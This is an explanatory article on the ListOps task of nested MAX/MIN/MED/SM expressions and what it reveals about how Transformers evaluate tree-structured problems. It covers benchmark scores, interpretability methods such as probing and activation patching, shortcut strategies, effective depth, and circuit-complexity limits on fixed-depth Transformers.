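# Why small algorithmic tasks such as ListOps are used to study how Transformers solve structured problems

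## What is a small algorithmic task, and how does a Transformer process one?

An algorithmic task is a synthetic problem in which a computer program generates the inputs and a known procedure gives the correct answer to each. Examples include long addition, checking whether a Boolean formula is true, and evaluating a nested arithmetic expression. Researchers train a small neural network from scratch on one such task, then examine its weights and internal activity to work out how it arrives at its answers. The network is usually a Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. ListOps is a standard task of this kind. Its inputs are nested lists of operations on digits, such as [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ], and its answer is always a single digit, in this case 9.

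A language model trained on ordinary text instead learns to assign high probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that came next in something a person wrote. There is no known procedure for finding the right continuation of an arbitrary sentence, so even when the model predicts correctly, there is no worked solution to compare its internal steps with. Nangia and Bowman (2018) also point out in *ListOps* that an English sentence often has several valid parses, and they designed their task so that each expression has exactly one.

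With four operators and ten digits, there are only 400 expressions made of one operator and two digits, so a researcher can test a network on every one. But there are 4³ × 10⁶, or 64 million, expressions with the same shape as [SM 4 [MIN 7 [MAX 2 5 ] 9 ] 8 ], which has three operators and six digits. With that many, researchers sample expressions instead of enumerating them, and a network cannot do well by memorising answers.

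The generator can also record the result of each inner operation, so the ground truth includes the intermediate steps as well as the final digit. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) use these results to train a network to write out the value of every operation, inner ones before outer ones. None of this shows what a given network does internally. It may have learned a shortcut, a procedure that gives correct answers on most test inputs without carrying out the intended computation.

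### The ListOps grammar

A ListOps expression is either a digit or an operator with a list of expressions after it:

- expression: a digit from 0 to 9, or [operator expression expression … ]
- operator: MAX, MIN, MED or SM

All nesting comes from the second rule, which refers back to "expression". MAX returns the largest item in its list, MIN the smallest, MED the median, and SM the sum modulo 10 (the last digit of the sum). For the list 8 2 6 4, the four results are 8, 2, 5 and 0. The median can be a fraction, such as 3.5 for the list 2 5, so a generator that must produce one-digit answers needs a rounding rule. Nangia and Bowman kept the operations easy because they mainly wanted to know whether a network could find the structure of an expression.

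The running example is the expression [SM 4 [MIN 7 [MAX 2 5 ] 9 ] 8 ]. As a tree, it has SM at the root, MIN one level below and MAX below that. Evaluation starts at the bottom. MAX of 2 and 5 is 5, so the middle list becomes MIN of 7, 5 and 9, which is also 5. The outer list then becomes SM of 4, 5 and 8, which is their sum modulo 10. They sum to 17, so the answer is 7. The expression has 12 tokens, because ListOps treats an opening bracket and its operator as one token. Its nesting depth, the number of operations on the longest chain from the outermost to the innermost, is 3.

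A program that reads the tokens once from left to right reaches each outer operation before the operations nested inside it. It has to keep every unfinished operation in memory until it reads the matching closing bracket.

| Position | Token | Unfinished operations and their partial results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [SM | SM: empty |
| 2 | 4 | SM: 4 |
| 3 | [MIN | SM: 4; MIN: empty |
| 4 | 7 | SM: 4; MIN: 7 |
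| 5 | [MAX | SM: 4; MIN: 7; MAX: empty |
| 6 | 2 | SM: 4; MIN: 7; MAX: 2 |
| 7 | 5 | SM: 4; MIN: 7; MAX: 5 |
| 8 | ] | SM: 4; MIN: 5 |
| 9 | 9 | SM: 4; MIN: 5 |
| 10 | ] | SM: 9 |
| 11 | 8 | SM: 7 |
| 12 | ] | answer: 7 |

The load peaks at positions 6 and 7, with three open operations and a partial result for each. Every further level of nesting adds another entry, so the memory that a left-to-right reader needs grows in proportion to depth, as Nangia and Bowman observe. (For MED the entry is bulkier than one number. The reader needs something like a tally of how often each digit has come up.)

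Depth figures are not always comparable across papers. Kim and No count operations along the longest chain, as above. Nangia and Bowman report an average depth of 9.6 for their dataset, but they measure it on binary parse trees, in which a longer list also makes a deeper tree. Their figure therefore does not mean nine or ten nested operations.

### Testing inside and outside the training range

Because researchers write the generator, they also decide how the test expressions differ from the training expressions. An in-distribution test uses new expressions from the same generator with the same settings, while an out-of-distribution test changes one or more of those settings. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) uses both kinds of test for ListOps. Its validation set has 2,048 sequences from the same distribution as the 500,000 training sequences, and several test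 sets of 10,000 sequences each vary the length, maximum depth and maximum number of arguments per list.

Depth is the setting that most directly tests whether a network has learned to evaluate trees. In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) tested networks on a related task, nested additions and multiplications modulo 10. Training expressions went up to depth 5, validation expressions to depth 6, and test expressions had depths 7 and 8. Every network they tried did well on new expressions of the depths seen in training, but only their modified Transformer remained accurate on the deeper ones, at 98%.

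Kim and No found a similar sharp drop in accuracy on ListOps. They trained an eight-layer Transformer with 11.9 million parameters on 200,000 expressions of depths 1 to 5, using plain random masking. It got 99.6% of the depth-5 expressions right, but only 33% at depth 6 and about 1% at depth 7. Their scoring is strict, since one wrong intermediate value fails the whole expression, but the same rule applied at depth 5.

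Deeper expressions tend to be longer, so a test of depth is usually also a test of length. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) allowed at most three arguments per list to focus on depth, but its test expressions, which were up to 30 levels deep, still reached 41,389 tokens. A network that fails on such inputs might be unable to handle the nesting, or it might just have trouble with positions that didn't appear in training. Csordás and colleagues reduced this problem by capping their arithmetic expressions at 50 tokens.

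### What happens inside a Transformer

A Transformer first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, which it looks up in a learned table. The running example becomes a sequence of 12 vectors. The Transformer also needs information about each token's position. In the running example, only the positions of the 9 and the 5 relative to the brackets show that the 9 belongs to MIN and the 5 to MAX.

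The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. It helps to picture a grid with one column per token and one row per layer, as Csordás and colleagues do. The running vector in each column is the residual stream. Layers never overwrite it. Each one reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers exchange information through it. For the vector h in column i after layer l, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

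h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where a is the output of the layer's attention heads and f the output of its feedforward part.

Attention heads move information between columns. Each head computes three vectors from every column's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To update column i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each column j that it can attend to and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head's output for column i is the weighted average of the value vectors. If the query at the first closing bracket (position 8) matches the keys at positions 6 and 7, the head copies information about the 2 and the 5 into column 8. A layer has several heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the stream.

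The feedforward part works on each column separately, applying two learned matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Roughly, attention brings the operands together in one column, and the feedforward part can then combine them. For example, a network needs both digits in the same column before it can compute the MAX of 2 and 5. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector from one column, often the last, into a score (a logit) for each possible answer, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

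One design choice that matters for nested lists is how far attention can reach. In language models that generate text from left to right, each column receives information only from itself and earlier columns. In other Transformers, such as Kim and No's, each column can receive information from the whole input. This difference affects where a result can be stored. In a left-to-right model, the column of [MAX at position 5 can never contain the result 5, because the 2 and the 5 come after it.

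The other choice is whether the layers share weights. In an ordinary Transformer, every layer has its own parameters. A "looped" or "universal" Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly. Csordás and colleagues argue that this should help because a network that composes operations in any order needs every operation to be available at every step. MAX is at the bottom of the running example, but it could be at the root of another expression. A network without sharing would have to learn MAX separately in each layer that might need it. Ito and colleagues use a shared layer, and their ListOps network has only 4,416 parameters.

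### Where the value 5 should appear

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's weights and activations (the vectors it computes while processing an input) to work out what procedure it carries out. Elhage and colleagues compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into decomposition (splitting the network into parts), description (saying what each part does) and validation (checking that the descriptions are right).

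*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) explains how a network does a task close to ListOps, then tests the explanation. The network had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was nested. Some channels detect opening brackets, an attention head averages those detections to estimate depth, and a second head writes the double bracket if the estimate is high enough. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the signal from its few opening brackets. This does happen, and the network then wrongly closes nested lists with a single bracket.

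If a trained Transformer evaluates the tree in the running example, MAX's result, 5, should exist somewhere in the residual stream before MIN's result does, and MIN's before the 7. In a left-to-right model, the obvious place for the 5 is position 8, the first closing bracket, because the end of the list is not certain before that token. A model with access to the whole input could store it elsewhere. For example, the construction of Ito and colleagues writes each result at the operator's token, which would put the 5 at position 5.

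In this example, though, 5 is an input token and also the result of both MAX and MIN, so finding "a 5" proves little. MAX and MIN always return a digit that was already in the expression or came from a deeper operation. Replacing the inner operation with [SM 2 4 ] gives a cleaner test because its value, 6, appears nowhere in the input.

The simplest way to study this is to plot the attention weights. If a head at position 8 puts its weight on positions 5, 6 and 7 and ignores the 4 and the 9, that is consistent with tree evaluation. The plot shows which positions the head read from, but not what information it moved or whether the answer depended on that information.

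A probe tests more directly what the activations contain. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations from one place (here, position 8 after some layer) to predict a chosen quantity (here, the value of the inner operation) across thousands of expressions. High accuracy on expressions held back from training shows that the quantity can be recovered from those activations, but not that later layers use it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) respects this distinction, labelling its probes descriptive and taking its causal evidence from a separate corruption test. The probe may also compute the value itself. If position 8 holds only copies of the 2 and the 5, a flexible enough classifier can learn to pick the larger.

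Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) seem to have run into this ambiguity in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.2-3B, an open language model from Meta, short expressions such as 2 + 3 * 3, and looked for the intermediate value (here 9) in the 4,401 cases that the model answered correctly. A linear probe could recover the value after the first layer. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to intermediate layers to see which token ranks highest there. The value ranked highest in only 63.6% of cases, and only from layer 16 on. One plausible reading is that the early layers hold the operands, from which a linear probe can estimate the result, and that the model computes the result much later. In every case where the value ranked highest, it did so only after a feedforward block, which fits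 the division of labour described above.

Ablation tests whether a network depends on a component by removing that component's contribution and observing the output. If removing a particular head makes the network fail on nested lists, the network needed that head, at least under that kind of removal. Ablation does not reveal what the head contributed, and the damage may come from the removal itself. Replacing an activation with zeros can put the network in a state it never met in training. Replacing it with an average is less disruptive but can also produce an unrealistic activation. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is the centre, a point that no real input produces. Substituting the activation from another real input avoids this problem. When Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues zeroed the attention output in Llama's first layer, 95.7% of the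 answers became wrong. This is weak evidence about arithmetic in particular, since removing a whole layer's attention that early probably disrupts much else.

Activation patching makes the substitution more precise by using two inputs that differ in one controlled respect. The clean input is the running example, with answer 7. The corrupted input has a 3 in place of the 5, so MAX gives 3, MIN gives 3, and 4 + 3 + 8 = 15, which makes the answer 5. The researcher runs the network on both inputs and stores the activations, then runs it on the clean input again, replacing the vector at position 8 after some layer with the one from the corrupted run. If the output switches from 7 to 5, the answer depended on the information in that vector. The reverse experiment puts the clean vector into the corrupted run and checks whether the output returns to 7. According to Rai and colleagues, the first direction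 finds components that are necessary for a behaviour, and the second finds components that are sufficient to restore it. They advise measuring the difference between the logits of the two candidate answers, which cancels out anything that raises both.

The tree also allows sharper predictions. Replacing the 5 with an 8 or a 9 changes MAX's result, but in both cases MIN then returns 7 and the final answer is 9. If the network treats the vector at this position as MAX's result and passes it on to MIN, patching in the vector from either input should therefore have the same effect on the output.

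Patching can show that the vector at position 8 decides the answer, but not whether the vector holds the computed maximum, 5, or both digits, 2 and 5, which a later layer might still have to compare. A probe helps distinguish these cases. If the vector controls the output, and a probe can recover the maximum from it but not the smaller digit, then the network has most likely computed MAX by that point.

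## What was ListOps built to test, and what does a high score show?

In 2018 several research groups were training networks to build their own parse tree for a sentence. Without correct trees to copy, the networks learned to parse only from whether they answered a later question correctly, an approach called latent tree learning. On a benchmark that tests whether one sentence implies another, the two leading latent tree designs, RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel, scored 83.3% and 84.6%, while a network given trees by a conventional parser scored 80.9%. But when Williams, Drozdov and Bowman examined the trees such networks had learned, they found no recognisable grammar. The trees also changed when the same design was trained again from different random starting weights.

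The networks may have failed to learn sensible trees because the sentence task can be done without them, or because they were incapable of learning to parse. More sentence tasks would not have settled the matter, since a network with bad trees might not have needed good ones. Nangia and Bowman therefore built a task that should be easy with the right tree and very hard without it. If latent tree networks failed even on this task, it would be much harder to argue that they could parse but had no reason to.

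### Why a tree should help

The sequential baseline was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one token at a time and stores everything it needs in a fixed-size vector. That vector has to hold a partial result for every list that is still open, however deep the expression gets.

A tree network instead combines two neighbouring pieces at a time, in the order given by the parse tree. In Nangia and Bowman's example, [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ], it combines [MAX with 2 and then the result with 9, which gives one vector for an unfinished MAX list whose largest item so far is 9. It separately builds [MIN 4 7 ] into a vector for 4, then merges the two vectors. No vector describes more than one unfinished list, however deeply the expression is nested.

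The order of merging within a list also matters because the operator comes first. A network that merged each list from the right would have to keep track of all the digits until it reached the operator and could summarise them. Nangia and Bowman's reference trees therefore always merge from the left.

The designers then tuned the dataset to make the difference between the two kinds of network as large as possible. They wanted a tree network with given parses to succeed at a small size and an LSTM to fail at a size ten times larger. Deeper nesting widened the gap, while harder arithmetic such as multiplication narrowed it, which was another reason to keep the operators simple. Because the designers selected for the LSTM's poor score on ListOps, that score is not an independent discovery about LSTMs. They also acknowledge that a large enough sequential network could in principle solve the task.

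The final dataset has 90,000 training and 10,000 test expressions, with an average depth of 9.6 on binary trees. These are their best results:

| Network | Source of the parse tree | Vector size | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeLSTM | given with the input | 48 | 94.7% |
| TreeLSTM | given with the input | 128 | 98.7% |
| LSTM | none | 128 | 73.3% |
| LSTM | none | 1,024 | 74.4% |
| RL-SPINN | learned | 128 | 64.8% |
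| ST-Gumbel | learned | 128 | 61.0% |

Making the LSTM's vector eight times larger raised its accuracy by only about one point. The networks that learned their own trees did worse than the LSTM, which used no trees. Nangia and Bowman suspected that these networks kept changing their parsing strategy during training, so the parts that do the arithmetic never had a stable structure to learn from.

The restarts support this. Each design was trained four times, and the agreement between trees from different runs was measured with an F1 score from 0 (no shared groupings) to 100 (identical trees). RL-SPINN scored 30.8 and ST-Gumbel 32.3. Randomly generated trees scored 30.1, so two runs of the same design agreed about as much as two random trees. Agreement with the correct trees also varied widely between runs, from 18.5 to 71.1 for RL-SPINN.

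Lack of data could have caused the latent tree networks' failure, so Nangia and Bowman extended the training set to 240,000, then 540,000 and finally 990,000 examples. The networks improved, but less than the LSTM did. Nangia and Bowman concluded that the two designs may be incapable of learning to parse. They tested only two, though, and the failure could come from how those two learned rather than from latent trees in general.

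Other designs soon succeeded. *Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses a stack of memory slots, each of which summarises one piece of the expression. For every new token, the network uses attention to choose the slot where the token belongs, then merges the smaller pieces that this choice completes. It resembles a shift-reduce parser, a standard parsing algorithm that keeps pieces on a stack and merges the top ones when a phrase is complete. Because the network's choices are gradual rather than all-or-nothing, ordinary gradient training works, whereas RL-SPINN needs reinforcement learning to train its parser.

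This network reached 99.97% on ListOps, and the trees that Shen and colleagues extracted from it matched the correct ones with an F1 of 100. In the same comparison, an ordinary Transformer with the same vector size got 57.4%. A Transformer that repeats one shared layer got 71.5%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points between runs. (Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin had already reached 99.2% with a latent tree LSTM and a better training method.)

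The stack allows a network to learn the procedure but does not guarantee that it will. When Shen and colleagues replaced the component that merges two pieces with a simpler one, accuracy fell to 63.1%. *NeurIPS 2019 Reproducibility Challenge Ordered Memory Baselines* (Borisov, D'Iorio and Hyacinthe, 2023) confirmed the main result, with 99.93% accuracy when the network was trained on the full training set. When the same network was trained on only the first 20,000 examples, it reached 61.15% after 50 passes through the data.

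### When a correct answer does not need the whole tree

Nangia and Bowman wrote that they knew of no reasonably effective strategy that differed dramatically from their reference parses. That is plausible for a network that has to get every expression right, but much less plausible for one that gets 60 or 70% right. In their own example, [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ], no digit is larger than 9, so the answer is fixed once the reader reaches the 9, and it would still be 9 if the inner list were replaced with any other expression, however deep.

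This is not a rare accident. Take a MAX list that contains four random visible digits and one nested list. The chance that at least one of the four is a 9 is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The same holds for MIN and 0. In the other cases the nested list matters only if its result is larger than all four visible digits. If that result is itself a uniformly random digit, the probability is

(0⁴ + 1⁴ + … + 9⁴) / 10⁵ ≈ 15%.

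A network that ignored the nested list and reported the largest visible digit would then be right about 85% of the time. How often the nested list decides the answer depends heavily on its operation. A MIN of three random digits decides it in only 2% of cases, while a MAX of three random digits decides it in 33%.

The operators differ in how often changing one argument changes the result. Suppose a list's n arguments are independent random digits, and one of them changes to a different random digit. The result of SM always changes, because adding a different digit changes the last digit of the sum. The result of MAX changes only if the larger of the old and new digits is greater than every other argument. The larger of two different random digits is x with probability x/45, and the other n − 1 arguments are all below x with probability (x/10)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing the product over x gives the first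 row of the table, and similar counting gives the second.

| Operator | 3 arguments | 5 arguments | 9 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX or MIN | 45% | 27% | 13% |
| MED | 61% | 50% | 39% |
| SM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If each operator has five arguments and the four operators are equally common, changing one argument changes the operator's result about half the time. The effect of several levels can only be roughly estimated, because nested results are not uniformly random (MAX tends to return high digits, for instance). If half of all changes get through each level, about 13% of changes to a digit three levels down would change the final answer, as would about 3% of changes to a digit five levels down.

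The effective depth of an expression is the nesting depth a solver must compute to get the answer. [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ] has a written depth of 2 but an effective depth of 1. Changing the 9 to a 3 makes the inner result, 4, the answer and raises the effective depth to 2, although the length, brackets and operators stay the same.

The result of an SM operation depends on every digit in its list, but computing it does not always require the tree. In [SM 3 [SM 4 [SM 5 6 ] ] ], working outward from the innermost brackets gives 1, then 5, then 8. Ignoring the brackets and adding all the digits gives 18, whose last digit is also 8. The inner brackets can also be ignored when a MAX is directly inside a MAX, or a MIN directly inside a MIN. This does not work for MED, since the median of a list of medians is generally not the median of all the digits. Nangia and Bowman found that RL-SPINN parsed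 one expression wrongly but still gave the right answer, 7, which they attributed to the first three operations all being SM.

Shen and colleagues also tested their network on logical formulas. Its agreement with the reference trees varied widely from run to run (an average F1 of 84.3, with a standard deviation of 14.4), but its accuracy stayed steady. On inspection, the trees that differed were still valid ways to compute the result. An accurate network can therefore disagree with the reference tree either because it found another valid way to compute the result or because its tree is wrong.

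The choice of operators can also make a dataset unintentionally easier. Borisov and colleagues tried another ListOps set, which added the operators First, Last and Product. First and Last return one argument and ignore the rest, which cuts off whole branches of the tree. With 20,000 training examples and 50 passes through the data, Ordered Memory got 92.21% on this set, compared with 61.15% on the standard one. Borisov and colleagues suspected that the operators were easier, the depth was different, or both. Their experiment does not show which, but a lower effective depth is a plausible explanation. The new set did not help every network, since RL-SPINN got 22% on it, compared with 45.6% on the standard one.

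A network could score 73% in several ways. It may evaluate shallow expressions fully and fail on deep ones, or evaluate the top two levels of every expression and guess the rest. It may also use a cruder rule, such as reading only the outermost operator and answering 9 for MAX, 0 for MIN, 4 for MED and any digit for SM. If each outer list has five random digits, this rule gets about 28% right. With nine digits it gets about 39%, because a longer list is more likely to contain a 9 or a 0. Nangia and Bowman describe the ten possible answers as balanced across the dataset, but the rule would still work if the answers were unbalanced for individual operators. So 10%, the score of random guessing, is too low a baseline for ListOps.

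A score like Ordered Memory's 99.97% is much more informative, because it allows only about three errors in 10,000 expressions, and no crude rule is that accurate. But it shows only how well the network handles the kinds of expression that the generator produces often. If very few test expressions have an effective depth above five, a network could fail on all of them and still score above 99%.

Two changes make the test more informative. Kim and No grade the intermediate results as well as the final answer, which shows when a solver has skipped an irrelevant branch. Csordás and colleagues designed a depth-controlled variant of ListOps that sets the depth a solver actually has to compute.

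### The long version and its scores

Most ListOps scores in papers about Transformers come from a later version of the dataset, which Tay and colleagues released in 2020. It is part of Long Range Arena, a collection of tasks for comparing networks on long inputs. This version of ListOps has inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, and its generator does not strictly control how deeply the lists are nested. The other tasks in the collection include classifying film reviews one character at a time and recognising images from a single long row of pixels.

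Standard attention compares every token with every other, so an input of 2,000 tokens needs 4 million attention scores per head in each layer. Researchers had proposed many variants to reduce this computation, and Long Range Arena tested them on the same tasks. On ListOps, the ordinary Transformer scored 36.4%. Reformer (37.3%), BigBird (36.1%), Linformer (35.7%) and Longformer (35.6%) scored about the same. Scores were far lower for Performer (18.0%), Linear Transformer (16.1%) and plain local attention (15.8%), in which tokens attend only to their neighbours.

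Readers can easily take such scores as a ranking of which kinds of attention can handle nested structure. Researchers also concluded from the benchmark that Transformers in general are poor at long-range dependencies, and used this to justify new architectures. One was S4, a state space model, which passes a running memory along the sequence by a linear rule instead of using attention. It scored 59.6% on ListOps.

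Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, argued that these comparisons mostly measured the effect of the training method. Long Range Arena trains each network from random weights, directly on the final answers. Practical Transformers are almost always pretrained to predict missing or upcoming tokens before they learn a particular task. The usual reason for omitting pretraining is that different data could favour one network over another. Amos and colleagues avoided this by pretraining each network only on the inputs of the task's own training set. For ListOps they hid 10% of the tokens, trained the network to fill them in, and then trained it on the answers.

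| Network | ListOps accuracy from scratch | After pretraining on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original settings | 36.4% | 59.8% |
| Larger Transformer, rotary position encoding | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| S4 | 59.6% | 61.3% |

The ordinary Transformer gained 23 points with no change to its design and no new data. That gain is larger than the spread between the best and worst attention variants in the original comparison, and it closed the gap between the Transformer and S4. According to Amos and colleagues, extra computing time does not explain the result, because the networks trained from scratch had stopped improving, and pretraining still helped when both methods used the same amount of computation. Pretraining on ordinary text helped much less on ListOps. Pythia 70M, a small language model, scored 43.1% with its pretrained weights and 41.2% with random ones.

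Amos and colleagues note that the ListOps gain is surprising. The digits are random, so a network can rarely work out a hidden one from its surroundings. But the brackets have to balance, so filling in hidden brackets might teach a network something about which list a token belongs to. This is a guess, and the paper's accuracy figures cannot confirm it.

Their criticism implies that a low score from one training recipe does not show that an architecture cannot represent the procedure for solving nested tasks, only that training with this recipe did not produce it. But the improved scores are hardly evidence of tree evaluation either. Every strong network in their comparison scored between about 60% and 63%, including two hybrids of attention and state space models. Such different designs might score this closely because they all learned to answer the same easier portion of the test, or because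 they all have the same difficulty with long inputs. Accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations without the effective depth of each test expression.

Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025) also relied on the idea that ListOps requires the whole input when they interpreted their results in *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*. They studied how much of the past different networks retain as they read. They rewrote each network as a rule that updates a memory from one token to the next, then examined the rule's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue near 1 keeps old information, and one near 0 discards it. They chose the long ListOps task because they considered every token in it essential. All the networks avoided values near 0 on this task, and they took this as support for their view that networks avoid forgetting where it harms performance.

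It is doubtful that solving ListOps requires remembering every digit. Amos and colleagues illustrate the task with [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3 ] 1 0 [MED 1 5 8 9 2 ] ], whose answer is 5, the result of the MED list. The answer is still 5 without the 4, the 3, the 1, the 0 and the whole MIN list. Even where every digit counts, as in a list of SMs, a solver can keep the result and forget the contents once it reaches the closing bracket. A good solver should therefore forget much of what it reads and keep only what it still needs. If the networks in this experiment did not, that may be a sign that they solved the task badly. Rickenbach and colleagues say that all the scores were low and that readers should treat their ListOps findings with caution.

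### Separating length, depth and number of arguments

Length, depth and the number of arguments tend to rise together, but the test sets in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* pull them apart. The networks trained on expressions of 5 to 40 tokens, at most 3 levels deep, with at most 9 arguments per list. The test sets then combined six length ranges, up to 200 tokens, with a depth limit of 3 or 5 and an argument limit of 9 or 14. (Two combinations are missing, because expressions of more than 80 tokens were left out where both limits kept their training values.)

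This lets researchers change one setting at a time. The table gives accuracies for three of the seven networks after training on a million examples. The first is a Transformer with sinusoidal position encoding, which adds a fixed pattern to each token's vector to mark its absolute position. The second is a Transformer with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The third, BBT-GRC, is a non-Transformer network that merges neighbouring tokens in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on, in the same balanced pattern wherever the brackets are. It uses the merging component that Shen and colleagues designed for Ordered Memory.

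| What changes | Length | Depth limit | Argument limit | Transformer (sinusoidal) | Transformer (ALiBi) | BBT-GRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21–40 | 3 | 9 | 89.6% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| More arguments | 21–40 | 3 | 14 | 80.0% | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| More depth | 21–40 | 5 | 9 | 45.2% | 41.4% | 46.5% |
| More length | 41–60 | 3 | 9 | 10.8% | 62.2% | 80.0% |

The three networks score about the same in the first row. Longer lists lower their accuracy by 1 to 10 points. Deeper nesting roughly halves the accuracy of all three, even though the expressions are no longer than those in training. Length affects them very differently. The sinusoidal Transformer drops to random guessing as soon as expressions exceed 40 tokens, probably because it never had to use the later positions in training. ALiBi loses 23 points and BBT-GRC loses 8. A test that used only expressions that were both longer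 and deeper would not have separated the failure on depth, which all three networks share, from the failure on length, which depends heavily on position encoding.

More training data did little to improve accuracy on deeper expressions. When the training set grew from 100,000 to a million expressions, the sinusoidal Transformer's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 89.6% on expressions within the training limits. With a depth limit of 5 and the same lengths, it rose only from 43.4% to 45.2%. On expressions of 41 to 60 tokens at the old depth limit, it fell from 15.3% to 10.8%. Accuracy on familiar expressions can therefore rise a lot with little or no improvement on unfamiliar ones.

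When expressions are both deeper and longer than those in training, the differences between designs shrink. With 41 to 60 tokens, a depth limit of 5 and at most 9 arguments, five of the seven networks, including an LSTM, ALiBi and BBT-GRC, score between 34% and 41%. The rule that reads only the outermost operator would score close to this on long lists, so scores in this range are poor evidence that a network evaluates even part of the tree. They also do not prove that it uses such a rule.

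The limits are also maxima, so a depth limit of 5 includes expressions of depth 1. An expression that is 5 deep needs at least 16 tokens if each list has two arguments, so few very short expressions can be that deep. This may be why ALiBi does about equally well on test expressions of 5 to 20 tokens whether the depth limit is 3 (70.5%) or 5 (71.4%).

Those 70% figures are also surprisingly lower than its 85.1% on expressions of 21 to 40 tokens, although both ranges lie within the training lengths. The sinusoidal Transformer has an even larger gap, scoring 33.3% on the shorter expressions and 89.6% on the longer ones. One possible reason is that a generator covering 5 to 40 tokens produced relatively few short expressions. If so, test inputs can fall within every stated limit and still be unusual for the network.

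None of the three settings fixes the effective depth. A test set with a depth limit of 5 still contains expressions like [MAX 2 9 … ], whose answer is 9 whatever the deeper levels contain, and the three networks' accuracy of 41 to 47% includes these. Their accuracy on expressions that require more than three levels of computation is therefore probably lower than the figures in the table.

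## What must a Transformer do to evaluate a nested list exactly?

An operation cannot run until all its arguments have values. In the running example, [SM 4 [MIN 7 [MAX 2 5 ] 9 ] 8 ], SM needs MIN's result and MIN needs MAX's. A Transformer layer updates all columns at once, so a column that reads from another column gets only what earlier layers left there. If layer 1 computes MAX, the network can compute MIN in layer 2 at the earliest, and SM in layer 3. Evaluating from the inside out therefore takes one round per level of nesting. In each round the network gathers a list's arguments in one column and combines them, which takes roughly one layer.

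Lists at the same level do not depend on each other, so one round can handle all of them. An expression with ten full levels and two arguments per list contains 1,023 operations but needs only ten rounds. A chain of ten operations, each inside the next, also needs ten. A bigger model with more heads or longer vectors does more work per round but does not save a round. (Fewer rounds are enough when the effective depth is smaller than the written depth, as in [MAX 9 … ].)

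An eight-layer Transformer that uses one layer for each level of nesting can therefore evaluate lists only up to depth 8. This limit applies only to that procedure, and a faster one might exist.

### The limit on a fixed number of layers

Complexity theory gives a limit that applies to every procedure, by comparing Transformers with circuits of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. As *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) explains, this corresponds to the running time on an idealised computer that does everything it can in parallel. Two classes of problems matter here:

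- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve, however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input. Each gate can read any number of inputs, and some gates check whether at least k of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length and each gate reads only a few inputs.

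Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC0. Each layer computes weighted averages over the columns and then applies the same small function to each column. Threshold gates can add any number of terms in a fixed number of steps, so a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce a layer. With a fixed number of layers, a longer input therefore makes the circuit for the whole network wider but no deeper. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each number inside the network grows at most logarithmically with input length. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that the limit also holds when the number of bits grows polynomially.

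The other half of the argument comes from *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME* (Buss, 1987), which proved that deciding whether a Boolean formula is true is complete for alternating log time. This class is essentially NC1 with the requirement that the circuits for different input lengths follow a regular pattern. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and every other problem in the class translates easily into it. *An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation* (Buss, Cook and colleagues, 1990) derived the algorithm in a new way and showed that the translation needs only fixed-depth circuits without threshold gates. So if a Transformer with a fixed number of layers could evaluate every Boolean formula, TC0 would contain all of NC1.

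ListOps has the same difficulty because any Boolean formula can be written in it. On the digits 0 and 1, MIN is AND and MAX is OR. NOT x is [MIN 1 [SM 9 x ] ]. If x is 0, the SM list gives 9 and MIN returns 1, and if x is 1, the SM list gives 0 and MIN returns 0. A network that evaluated ListOps at every depth could therefore evaluate every Boolean formula. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) uses a similar translation for questions whose parts form a tree. For these questions, a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the question's length is enough, but a constant number is not, again assuming that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

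Computing the values in a nested list is harder for a Transformer than matching its brackets. Chiang points out that fixed-depth Transformers can check whether a formula's brackets match, because this only requires counting, but cannot work out whether the formula is true.

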